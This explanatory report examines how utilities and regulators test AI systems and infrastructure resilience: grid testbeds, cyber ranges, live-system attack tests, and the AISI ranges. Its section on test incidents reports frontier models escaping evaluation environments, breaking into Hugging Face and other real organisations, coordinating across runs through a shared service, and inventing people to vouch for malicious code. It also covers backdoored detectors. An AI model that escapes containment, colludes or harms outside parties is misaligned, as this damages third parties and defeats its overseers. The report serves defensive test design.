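The instructions might matter as much as the model. C succeeded in 45 of 60 runs (75%) under false readings. Those successes could be split as 19 out of 20 with the instruction to warn about conflicting readings, 17 with the checklist and 9 with the brief version. If so, rewriting a paragraph of instructions would be a much cheaper improvement than changing supplier.

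If a run takes 15 minutes and costs $2 in fees to the model's supplier, the whole experiment costs $2,880. It takes 360 hours if the runs are done one at a time, or 18 hours with 20 at once. Staff time would probably cost far more, because somebody who knows the network has to build the four environments and decide the correct ranking in each. Each new component multiplies the number of runs, and so the cost. For example, adding three ways for operators to phrase a request would bring the total to 4,320 runs.

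The utility could save money by starting from one configuration and changing one component at a time, which takes only 9 configurations and 180 runs. But if it started from A with the log alone, it would never test C with the map, so it would miss the best performer under false readings.

When a utility tests many configurations, some will score well by luck. If all 72 had a true success rate of 80%, about 5 would succeed in at least 19 of their 20 runs. The utility should therefore run its chosen configuration again on new storms before relying on its score. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 300 runs without a failure. Doing this for all the configurations would take 21,600 runs, but doing it for the chosen one alone would add only about $600 to the bill.

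### Finding the limit

Stormbreaker's other method, limit discovery, makes a scenario progressively harder until the model fails. For the alarm assistant, testers could start at 100 alarms an hour and keep doubling the rate. Suppose the assistant ranks the alarms correctly in all 20 runs at 100 and 200 an hour, but in only 18 at 400 and 7 at 800. The utility could then tell its crews to sort alarms manually above 200 an hour, and have them practise switching at that rate.

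The limit also depends on what counts as failure. In this example, it is between 200 and 400 alarms if every run must succeed, and between 400 and 800 if only half must.

A limit also applies only to the kind of difficulty the testers increased. The assistant might cope with 400 alarms an hour when the map works but only 150 when it doesn't. An intruder would look for difficulties the testers hadn't tried, so the limit is a better guide to how the assistant will perform in a storm than in an attack.

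The method can also be used to study attackers. Testers could strengthen a simulated substation's defences step by step until an AI agent could no longer break in, then repeat the test whenever a stronger model came out. A utility could use the results to estimate how soon its own defences would stop being good enough. However, the simulation might leave out the staff who could notice an intruder at a real substation.

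### What the laboratories have published

The department has announced both Livermore testbeds, but as of December 2026 there is no publicly known technical paper, code or test result from either. Outsiders can't check which attacks Mjölnir runs or how it calculates its scores, and they don't know whether Stormbreaker has changed any utility's choice of model. Unpublished results may exist, since the testbeds are meant for companies to test their own systems.

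*PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores an AI agent on a complete grid study. The agent inspects a simulated network, searches for dangerous failures, checks them by calculation, proposes a remedy and writes a report. The pilot tested simultaneous failures of two parts of the network, using variants of a standard model with 39 buses, the points where lines and equipment connect. Each agent gets a fixed number of checks, so it needs to choose them well, since a network with 1,000 lines has 499,500 possible pairs of failed lines. The benchmark also distinguishes findings backed by a calculation from unsupported answers, which control room operators should want to know about any assistant that advises them. The pilot's network was tiny, and its simplified physics covers overloaded lines but not voltage problems.

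Sandia National Laboratories, which also works for the department, has published results from Communications and Cybersecurity for the Energy Edge (C2E2), a project that aims to use AI to detect attacks on the grid and locate the affected equipment. Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* (2026) reports that a conventional machine-learning model had trouble detecting sophisticated attacks because they can keep readings within their normal ranges. The team, led by Georgios Fragkos, spent about two months preparing data to make the differences visible, and the model then detected threats with 85% accuracy.

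They then gave most of the preparation to an LLM. It receives a text description of the components, their locations and connections, and what the sensors measure, and produces a clean dataset for a conventional model, which reports whether there is a threat and where. Training now takes a couple of hours, and accuracy is 95%. If both accuracy figures came from the same data, the new method removed two-thirds of the errors.

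The Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) gives a 95% figure for detecting and locating threats but does not explain what the team measured it on. Sandia National Laboratories' *Using words to look for glitches* describes an experiment more clearly. It covers a paper by the team that won an award at an engineering workshop in October 2025. The researchers simulated an attack on solar inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid. They used a standard 123-bus model to represent a hypothetical network with 45 rooftop solar systems and 19 electric vehicles. The attack targeted the inverter controls that respond when voltage rises too high. The team turned the simulated data into text, processed it with a language model and fed the result into two simple classifiers, which sort cases into categories. The laboratory reports that both were very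 successful at identifying and locating the attack, but gives no percentages.

If the 95% figure comes from this experiment or a similar one, it applies to a single simulated network and perhaps a single type of attack. In July 2026, Fragkos still hoped to run tests with a real utility.

A utility would need separate figures for a detector's false alarms and missed attacks, not just its overall accuracy. If attacks made up 5% of the test data, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 95% accurate. A detector that checked the grid every five minutes and misclassified 5% of normal readings would raise about 14 false alarms a day, or more than 5,000 a year, and operators would probably stop paying attention before a real attack occurred.

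False alarms will do more harm if software acts on them. CyPhyAI, another Sandia project under AI-FORTS, is meant to choose responses to an attack and either recommend them or carry them out itself. If it acted on a false alarm, it could cause a real disconnection.

The language model in C2E2 could also invent data, which the detector would treat as measurements. Fragkos calls this problem "still a big question mark", and the team will next work on ways to explain the model's output. Sandia's GANDALF project will continue the work and develop methods to quantify such hallucinations.

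Attackers might also tamper with the detector during training. *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) studies this danger for the same kind of attack on voltage controls, also using a 123-bus model. A backdoored detector could do well in an experiment like Sandia's and then fail to raise an alarm when the attacker used the trigger. C2E2 would therefore be a good candidate for Mjölnir.

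### From the component to the service

Sandia's Scaled Testing for AI Systems (STAISYS) is the AI-FORTS project that could provide the most information about the service itself. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, researchers will put AI into emulated energy systems, in which software reproduces the behaviour of real equipment, and simulate attacks on it. They plan to model the stages of an attack, run experiments at scale, and estimate the impact of different kinds of attack, along with the uncertainty of those estimates. If the emulated grid also included customers, testers could report how many lost power after an attacker misled the assistant. Sandia has published the goals of STAISYS but no results.

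Even so, tests on an emulated grid don't include tired operators, and the harm an AI system does depends partly on whether people notice its mistakes. A model that scores better in the laboratory can therefore do worse in the control room. Suppose model D ranks 10% of alarm bursts wrongly, but its mistakes are so odd that operators catch 80% of them. Model E ranks only 5% wrongly, but its mistakes look sensible and operators catch 20%. Operators using D would handle 2% of bursts wrongly and those using E 4%, yet a laboratory that counted only the models' own errors would recommend E.

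The utility could get a rough estimate of these catch rates cheaply by asking a few operators to review recorded rankings at a desk. The operators would probably catch more wrong rankings than they would on a real night shift, because they would know to look for mistakes. A better test would mix wrong rankings into an ordinary simulator session without telling the crew which ones were wrong.

Laboratory runs also tend to end just as recovery would begin. When the assistant fails at 800 alarms an hour, the testers record a failure and start the next run. The utility still does not know how long its operators would need to take over or whether they would find the right switching plans, although the hours after the failure determine the shape of the resilience curve.

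Laboratory tests are still well worth doing because they cost little. When a supplier replaces its model, a utility could repeat all 1,440 runs in less than a day. Two utilities could also compare their results if both recorded the exact instructions, tools and environment they used. Some tests of AI that acts on equipment also need real hardware. The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) can test AI-enhanced control systems on its own full-scale power grid.

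## Replica power grids and cyber ranges

Some failures are too dangerous to cause on a working network. A utility can't let testers wreck one of its generators or black out a city to see whether its staff could restore power, but it can run both tests on a copy that serves no customers. The copy might be a real stretch of grid disconnected from the rest, or a cyber range, which is an isolated network that resembles a real one and lets people try out attacks and defences safely.

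Other failures are too rare for utilities to learn from experience. If attackers blacked out a whole region, utilities might have to restart the grid without power, phones or the internet. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* notes that nobody has attempted such a recovery, because no attack on that scale has happened.

What testers can learn from a replica depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the real system in the respects that matter to the result. A simulated screen may be enough to test whether operators notice that an alarm assistant is ranking alarms wrongly, but testers need a real circuit breaker to find out whether it still opens on command after ten years closed.

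### The National SCADA Test Bed

Control rooms operate distant equipment through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems. These are part of a utility's operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. Suppliers designed many SCADA systems for closed networks, and utilities later connected them to the internet. According to the Department of Energy fact sheet *National SCADA Test Bed*, energy companies and their suppliers found it hard to look for weaknesses in systems that were in use, or to check a security fix before installing it.

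Since 2003, the National SCADA Test Bed has provided a place to test power grid control systems away from the live grid. Five national laboratories contributed 17 facilities, which included 61 miles of high-voltage transmission line, seven substations and computer models. Idaho National Laboratory's *INL Cyber Security Research* describes the lab's part as a working model at or near full scale, more realistic than a computer simulation.

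Suppliers provided their control systems for testing, and energy companies let the researchers check the results at real sites. Customers of several suppliers also jointly paid for extra assessments, which was sensible because companies that use the same product benefit from the same repair. Twenty assessments led suppliers to develop 11 designs that were more secure. When the department published the fact sheet, 21 of the improved systems were in use, a small number for a country with about 3,000 electric utilities.

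The programme also shared its findings without revealing whose products were affected. Idaho National Laboratory's *Vulnerability Analysis of Energy Delivery Systems* (2011) described the weaknesses that its assessors had routinely found between 2003 and 2010, so utilities could check their own systems for them. The laboratories also trained more than 1,900 people from energy companies.

The test bed had real power lines and control systems, but the laboratories used it to look for flaws in the equipment and did not measure how long customers would be without power if an attacker exploited one. To measure that, they would have had to add a control-room crew and let the attack run its course.

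### The Aurora test

In Idaho National Laboratory's best-known experiment, researchers sent commands to a 27-ton generator through a replica of a power plant's control system. A generator has to turn in step with the grid it feeds. The commands disconnected this one and reconnected it out of step several times, and the mechanical shocks wrecked it. The three-minute experiment took place on 4 March 2007, according to a Department of Homeland Security report found by the security consultant Dale Peterson. A video that CNN obtained that year shows the generator shaking, smoking and stopping.

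The test took almost a year to plan and cost more than $2 million, according to Waltman's *Aurora*, an article based on government documents. It was this elaborate partly because people in the industry doubted that a cyberattack could break heavy machinery. Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed* says industry experts wrote the test plan, installed the generator as a real plant would have and checked the results.

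Wrecking one generator showed that such damage was possible. The test could not show how often an attacker would succeed, because the researchers had the laboratory's help and no plant staff were trying to stop them. CNN's sources said the same attack could work on the huge generators that produce most of the country's electricity, but that was a judgement by engineers, since the test had used a much smaller machine. The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, records that the test caused concern across the industry and now uses it to explain the threat to other generators.

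Fixing the problem took far longer than the test. In June 2007 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, sent utilities a list of protective measures to adopt voluntarily. It then asked them only whether their plans were complete, in progress or not being carried out. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, thought this too vague, and its staff interviewed 30 utilities for six to eight hours each.

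FERC's chairman, Joseph Kelliher, told Congress in 2008 that almost all of the 30 utilities interviewed had made progress but that "in large part, the Aurora threat remains" (*Summary of Testimony of The Honorable Joseph T. Kelliher*). Congressman John Dingell described the same interviews more harshly, saying that only two or three of the 30 had dealt with the problem adequately (*Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman*). More than three years passed before NERC told power companies that they had to protect themselves (SC Magazine, *NERC requiring power companies to mitigate Aurora flaw*).

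Secrecy was partly to blame. All 30 utilities asked FERC's staff for more information about the attack and how to prevent it. The government had kept the test report from the public, but in 2014 it released 840 pages of documents to someone who had asked about a different "Operation Aurora". Kelliher thought the alternatives were poor too. A compulsory standard took years to write, and the public process would reveal the weakness. A voluntary warning was quick but so general that utilities interpreted it differently.

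An AI testbed would face the same choice if it found a dangerous fault in an assistant that many utilities used. The fault might be easier to repair, because the supplier of a hosted model can change it for every customer at once. But if the fault were in how utilities had connected the assistant to their equipment, engineers would have to visit each site, as they did for Aurora.

### Restarting a grid on Plum Island

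Aurora tested how an attack could break part of a grid. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called RADICS to help utilities recover from such an attack. Its engineers worked on a "black start", restarting a dead grid without power from outside. A generator energises one substation, which passes power to the next, and so on along a route called a crank path.

DARPA wanted to test new tools for detecting attacks, checking the state of the grid and keeping emergency communications separate from infected networks. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) describes the testbed that the University of Illinois built for this on Plum Island, off Long Island, where the government could disconnect part of the island from the wider grid. The testbed had miniature substations with equipment that utilities commonly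 use, live power lines between them, and safeguards for workers. E&E News' *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* gives the voltage of the lines as 13.2 kilovolts.

DARPA held seven exercises there or in the laboratory between 2017 and 2020. Participants had to get power to a "critical asset" while a team of professional attackers tried to stop them. In the November 2018 exercise, which Defense One (2018) attended, only one mock utility still had power, and the crews had seven days to extend that power substation by substation. They also had to synchronise two utilities' supplies, according to CyberScoop. Twelve companies sent volunteers over the last two years of the programme. By the final exercise, three mock utilities had to negotiate over who would supply whom.

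Some of the most useful results concerned the tools' weaknesses. Tim Yardley, who led the work on the testbed, said that some tools relied on assumptions that probably wouldn't hold in a real emergency (University of Illinois, *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*). Sensors from another DARPA programme, which monitored controllers for abnormal radio emissions, could not handle the harsh conditions at first. The team improved them over several exercises, and in the last one they supplied alerts to the crews.

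In the early exercises, the researchers operated their own tools. In the seventh, in October 2020, volunteers from utilities and the National Guard operated them instead. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, called this a milestone because research tools often work only for the people who built them. An AI testbed should copy this step, because if the supplier's engineers sit beside the control-room crew during a test, the result partly reflects the engineers' skill.

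DARPA concluded that the tools could catch threats on the grid, but its closing account does not compare restoration times with and without them. Comparing the first and last exercises would prove little, because the exercises became harder over the years and the volunteers became more familiar with them. A better design would have given some crews the tools and others only their usual equipment in the same scenario. The utility needs the same kind of baseline for its alarm assistant.

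The Plum Island exercise also lacked the scale of a real grid, which can have tens of thousands of points to model during a restart. No households or hospitals were waiting for power, and the volunteers knew an attack was coming. RADICS is still the closest precedent for the physical half of a national AI testbed, because it combined live wires, real operators, hostile attackers and several organisations. GridEx, the North American industry's regular exercise, involves many more organisations, but its participants rehearse decisions rather than switch live equipment.

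### Two government facilities with outside users

The United States also has a range for military systems, the National Cyber Range. DARPA began developing it in the late 2000s, and the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center took it over in 2012. Defence programmes use it to find weaknesses in weapons and networks, and military cyber units train on it. Staff can build a network for one event, keep events at different classification levels separate, and wipe the equipment afterwards. The range serves the armed forces and their contractors, so a city water company would need a different facility.

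The UK Telecoms Lab, which serves a civilian sector, is funded by the British government and run by the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. Mobile operators, equipment suppliers and academics can use it to test the security, resilience and performance of network equipment. The government planned it after deciding in 2020 that operators had to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Operators then needed new suppliers, and those suppliers needed a realistic network on which to show that their products worked.

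At these facilities, as at the SCADA test bed, users bring what they want to test and the government provides surroundings they could not easily build. This arrangement would also suit an AI supplier that has an assistant to sell but no substations to test it in.

### Frontier models as attackers

Governments now use cyber ranges to measure how well AI can carry out cyberattacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes two ranges built by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Last Ones represents a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, while Cooling Tower represents an industrial control system and takes 7. An agent has to complete the steps in order, and the testers record how far it gets. Among seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each tenfold increase in the computing power used per attempt added roughly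 the same amount of progress. The researchers found no point at which more computing power stopped helping.

Newer models did much better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), published in May, reports that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. It was the first model to complete both, and a month or two earlier no model had completed Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because six successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%, and three with about 7% to 65%.

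AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens and thinks more would have raised the scores. In its separate set of shorter tasks, the length of task the best models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend.

The ranges are easier than a real target in other ways. AISI describes them as small, undefended networks, and the agent starts with access. In its comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI (2026) adds that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and that an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alert.

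The last point could change the result considerably. Suppose an AI attacker succeeds in 30% of its attempts, as Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower. On an undefended network, five independent attempts would give it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. If defenders noticed half of its failed attempts and then shut it out for good, its chance would be at most 46%, even with no preset limit on attempts. The 50% detection rate is invented, and measuring the real one would require human defenders. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges.

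AISI's results are therefore good evidence that AI can carry out a long attack without help, but weak evidence about what would happen to a particular utility. They also indicate what open-weight models may soon be able to do. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, although it warned that this lag might not hold for the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If it does hold, a utility that can't withstand the best closed model in a cyber range has perhaps half a year before anyone can download a similar model.

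### Tests that reached the outside world

A range with a capable attacker inside it can also endanger people outside it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also reached real organisations. AISI also had an incident a week after OpenAI's disclosure.

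| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet connection | None intended, but the models got past the barrier | Open by mistake at an outside testing partner | Open on purpose |
| Outside targets | Hugging Face, and accounts on other services | Three organisations in the first three incidents, and a fourth incident found later | A public software project and the people who maintain it |
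| Time before the tester noticed | About 9 days after the models reached Hugging Face | About 3 months for the earliest of the first three, and 7 for the fourth | About 3 days |

The models in all three cases ran without some of the filters that block cyberattacks in public versions, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. OpenAI (2026) says its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026), an academic comparison of the incidents, reports that the models saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's staff had detected and stopped them before OpenAI made contact. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, another technology company.

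Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 test runs, six of which led to unauthorised access. In the most serious incident, a model reached several hundred rows of a company's live data. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could contact had not noticed anything. The review missed a January incident, which Anthropic (2026) discovered in August while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. Raftari adds that Google's Gemini reached three real organisations in a test in May, though Google says that it stopped each time.

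Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic had generally reviewed samples after the fact, and that method was unlikely to find the problem.

The rate was much higher at AISI, whose *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but conceded that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

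How much the models are to blame for this is disputed. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure, because its models had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. A month later it also blamed the models for explaining away evidence that the targets were real and for being willing to do harm to finish a task. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped on realising that a target was real, but that was a single run. In September AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had, so newer models do not always behave better (AISI lists the finding among its updates).

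In response, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee again called on financial firms to prepare for AI-related cyber risks, according to LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns*. The incidents are also relevant to the design of any national testbed, which would put the same kind of models next to copies of power grids and payment systems.

### Requirements for isolation

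First, nothing inside the range may have a route to public systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks its testing partners to run cyber tests without internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the test environment. Partners should check the isolation before every test, since Anthropic's own incidents happened because everyone assumed that somebody had closed the connection. They should also have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment. One barrier is not enough, because OpenAI had one in place and it failed.

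The control plane, the systems staff use to start, watch, reset and stop a test, should be separate from anything an agent can touch. At OpenAI, agents in different runs left messages for one another on an internal service that the runs shared, and so cooperated when each was supposed to be working alone. AISI also saw agents reuse accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Wiping the range between runs, as the National Cyber Range does between events, would deal with most of this. In a replica grid, the devices that protect staff and expensive equipment should also run on wiring that no agent can control, because the Aurora test damaged a generator through its own protective controls.

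Every simulated person and organisation in the range should have a synthetic identity. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real one. A range should use address endings such as .test throughout, which internet standards reserve so that they can never belong to a real site. Its invented staff need passwords that work nowhere else. The testers' identities need protecting too. In April AISI reported that, despite precautions, an agent in one of its sealed environments had named the institute and inferred who one of its operators was.

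Decoys are fake targets that no honest participant has any reason to touch. A range might contain an imaginary neighbouring utility or a fake supplier's website, each with an alarm attached. An agent that attacks one has left its permitted scope without harming anyone outside the range. Without decoys, a sealed range would record only a failed connection, and testers would learn little about what the agent would have done next. However, a decoy can't show whether the agent believed the target was real. An agent can also mistake real companies for part of the exercise, as Anthropic's models did.

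Testers should also write down in advance the conditions that will stop a run. On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and the staff on call let the test continue. The break-in at Hugging Face began about two weeks later. Staff who want their results will be tempted to dismiss an alert, so the run should stop automatically when it meets the written conditions, and only someone outside the team should be able to restart it.

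Agents also need a way to stop when they get stuck. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if the task could be done only by breaking the rules. Anthropic tells partners to confirm that each task has a solution and to state restrictions as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts that might be false. Raftari suggests letting an agent report that it is stuck instead of looking for a workaround.

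Finally, someone other than the test team should watch the runs as they happen. AISI's general security team caught its incident by noticing unusual traffic, and the institute has since promised monitoring that can block an action during a test. The outside monitor should also be able to confirm that the records are complete. Anthropic's first review failed because it left some out. OpenAI brought in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the June alert.

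### What isolation costs

Each of these measures makes a range less realistic. AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and an agent that can't look anything up may do worse than it would in a real attack. A utility that withstood the restricted agent might therefore overestimate its security. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time and plans finer controls on what agents can reach.

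Much of the lost realism has a substitute, though none is perfect.

| Realistic feature | Danger of including it | Safer substitute | What the substitute leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The live internet | An agent attacks strangers | Stored copies of selected websites and software libraries | Whatever the builders did not think to copy |
| Staff accounts and emails | Stolen passwords work elsewhere | Invented staff | Forgotten accounts and bad habits that build up over years |
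| The utility's network plan | A leak would help real attackers | A different network that behaves similarly | Oddities of particular sites |
| Neighbouring utilities and phone companies | A mistake disturbs their service | People who play those companies | Real delays, and real arguments over priority |
| The supplier's hosted model | An agent could use the connection to get out | One relayed connection that staff can cut | Very little, but the range still has an opening |

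A test needs fidelity only where the result depends on it, which makes the trade-off between fidelity and isolation less severe. To find out whether a crew can run the network after the alarm assistant's supplier goes offline, testers need real operators, accurate alarms and a way to disconnect the supplier. They don't need an AI attacker, so they don't need most of the isolation. A test of an AI attacker needs a realistic network and strong isolation, but perhaps not live high-voltage lines. Testers can later replay its successful attacks step by step on physical equipment, without the agent.

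The testers should also measure how faithful the replica is, for example by rerunning a storm that the utility has already been through. Suppose customers lost the equivalent of 3.2 hours of full service in last winter's storm, but only 2.1 hours in the replica with the same weather and number of staff. The replica would then understate the loss by about a third, and the testers should not trust a narrow pass until they know why. The cause might be that the replica's crew answers every phone call immediately.

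Testing on a replica won't reveal connections that nobody knows about, because engineers build the replica from the utility's records. It will not include a modem that a contractor installed years ago and never documented, or an unrecorded connection between an office printer and a substation. An intruder on the real network might find either in an afternoon. To find them first, a utility has to let someone attack the live system.

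## Attack tests on the live systems of banks and government

Since 2014, large British financial firms have let hired testers attack their live systems under CBEST, a scheme the Bank of England runs with the Financial Conduct Authority. CBEST uses threat-led penetration tests, which are authorised attacks that copy the methods of the criminals or hostile states most likely to target the firm. According to Vigilance Security Magazine's *Bank of England works with CREST to deliver cyber security framework*, it was the first scheme of its type led by a central bank. EU law now requires similar tests.

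### How a CBEST test works

The regulators usually choose which firms to test, though a firm can volunteer or an incident can prompt a test. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the 2024 guide for participants, gives the firm 40 working days to respond to the regulators' letter. The firm then appoints a control group, a few senior people who manage the test and are the only staff who know about it. The security team must not know, because the test measures whether they notice the attack. If the control group suspects that other staff have found out, it has to tell the regulators immediately.

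The regulators name the important services to test, such as payments. The control group proposes the systems that support each service, and the two sides agree on what the attackers should try to do to those systems: steal data, alter it or make it unavailable.

The firm hires two accredited companies, one to study the threat and one to carry out the attack. The first spends about ten weeks collecting what a real attacker could find out, such as staff names, exposed servers and leaked documents. It touches the firm's systems as little as possible, to avoid alerting the security team. Real attackers may have months to prepare and can break the law, so the firm partly compensates by giving the researchers background on its systems. The researchers then write scenarios modelled on actual attacks. If they discover a serious weakness, the firm can fix it at once, and the second company can later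 act as if it were still there.

The attack lasts about 14 weeks and takes place on live systems unless there is a legal or ethical obstacle. The attackers usually report their progress every week. If they get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg up" to the next stage, for example by supplying a working staff account, so that the test also covers the inner defences. The control group can halt the attack at any time if it threatens a service. In a destructive scenario, the attackers may stop once they are in a position to do the damage.

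Afterwards the attackers interview the security team and score how well it detected and responded to them, but the firm doesn't pass or fail. The regulators receive these scores without the firm vetting them first. At a review meeting, the attackers say what they could have achieved with more time. The firm writes a repair plan, the regulators comment on it, and supervisors track the repairs for 6 to 12 months or longer.

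| | Knows in advance | Sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | Yes | The full reports |
| Security team | No | Takes part in the review after the attack |
| Regulators | Yes | The reports, without staff names or technical details |
| The two hired companies | Yes | They write most of the reports |
| Other firms and the public | No | Anonymised findings from many tests together |

The firm pays the testers and has reasons to want a flattering result. Testers therefore have to tell the regulators if the firm leaves a vulnerable system out of the test, tips off its security team or presses the testers to soften the report. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, its latest summary of findings, also urges firms to change testers between assessments. Regulators will ask firms that don't to explain why.

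### The European versions

The European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a common framework for attack tests on live systems, in 2018. Each country could decide whether to adopt it, and the common rules made it easier for countries to accept each other's tests. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for the financial firms that national authorities select. The European Central Bank updated TIBER-EU in 2025 to match DORA.

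| | CBEST | TIBER-EU (2018) | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes the test | Firms the regulators select, and volunteers | Each country decides | Firms the authorities select, but not the smallest |
| How often | When the regulators ask | Each country decides | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |
| Who attacks | Accredited outside companies | Outside companies | Outside companies, or the firm's own staff under conditions |
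| Recognition abroad | Joint tests, if the other authority agrees | Common rules to make recognition easier | A certificate that other EU authorities can rely on |

Under DORA, a firm needs its authority's approval to use its own staff as attackers, and it must use outsiders for every third test. The largest banks, those classed as significant, must always use outsiders. The threat research must always come from outside the firm. Internal testers are cheaper and can attack more often, but they already know the network and may hesitate to embarrass colleagues.

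With recognition, a bank that operates in five EU countries does not need five separate tests. Britain is outside the EU, so a firm that wants one test to count in both places needs the foreign authority to agree to a joint test, which must also meet CBEST's minimum criteria.

DORA also allows several firms that share a technology supplier to take part in a pooled test of that supplier, if separate tests might harm its other customers. This arrangement would suit an AI company whose model runs in dozens of banks.

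### What the tests have found

The 2025 summary covers 13 assessments, in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, about 36 per firm. A tactic is a single step in an attack, such as obtaining a password or moving from one computer to another. The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, staff who were tricked, or a malicious insider. Attackers found passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, and some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling.

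Many of these weaknesses also appear in the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* and the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic*.

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords stored where an intruder could find them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts with more access than they need | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poorly separated networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaps in monitoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
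| Sensitive details in job descriptions or on social media | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No second login check on critical systems | Yes | Yes | Advice given, but not listed as a finding |
| Helpdesks that don't verify callers | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

*Agents of Change, Indeed*, from the newsletter rationals, describes the repetition as the regulators' own record of "unfinished business". That may be right, but the summaries can't confirm it because they don't give the number of firms with each weakness or how many had taken the test before. If the regulators test mostly different firms each year, the next summary could look the same even if every tested firm had made its repairs.

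The small number of firms adds to the problem. If only one firm in five stored passwords badly, a random group of 13 would still include at least one such firm 95% of the time, so the weakness could turn up almost every year. The true share is probably higher than one in five, because the regulators describe the listed weaknesses as the most common or significant ones.

The repetition is stronger evidence about firms that had not yet taken the test. The regulators publish the summaries so that other firms can fix the same problems before an attacker finds them. Some firms tested in 2025 still had exposed passwords even though they could have read two earlier warnings, so publishing a list of common weaknesses apparently isn't enough to get rid of them.

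The Bank's own explanation is that quick repairs can fix an immediate flaw but leave its cause in place, such as a poor record of what equipment the firm owns. If this is the main reason, nearly all of an attack test's value depends on the repairs that follow it. The regulators could check by comparing each firm's first test with its second, and could publish, without naming the firms, how many weaknesses came back.

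The number of successful attacks will never fall to zero, though. Attackers given 14 weeks and some help will nearly always find a way in, and as firms close the easy routes, the attackers will report harder ones. It would be more useful to know how far they got without help and how long they went unnoticed. The 2023 summary included some encouraging examples, such as firms whose staff or automated systems removed the attackers before they could affect an important service.

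### Updating CBEST for frontier AI

Weak passwords matter more when the attacker is an AI agent. *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), by A&O Shearman, a law firm that has seen such attacks, describes agents that collect passwords from file stores and code and try them on many systems at once. Frontier models also help attackers turn a newly published software fix into a working attack within hours, often before firms have installed it.

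In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury warned that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do, at greater speed and lower cost. After the Bank's July report on financial stability, UK Finance, the industry's trade body, noted that the Bank was considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, a similar scheme it introduced in 2024 for a wider range of firms. The emphasis was on several firms being hit at once and having less time to respond. By November the Bank was updating CBEST to reflect attackers' changing abilities and planned to include frontier AI in its 2027 operational stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Neither UK Finance nor Business Quarter explains how the test attacks themselves will change.

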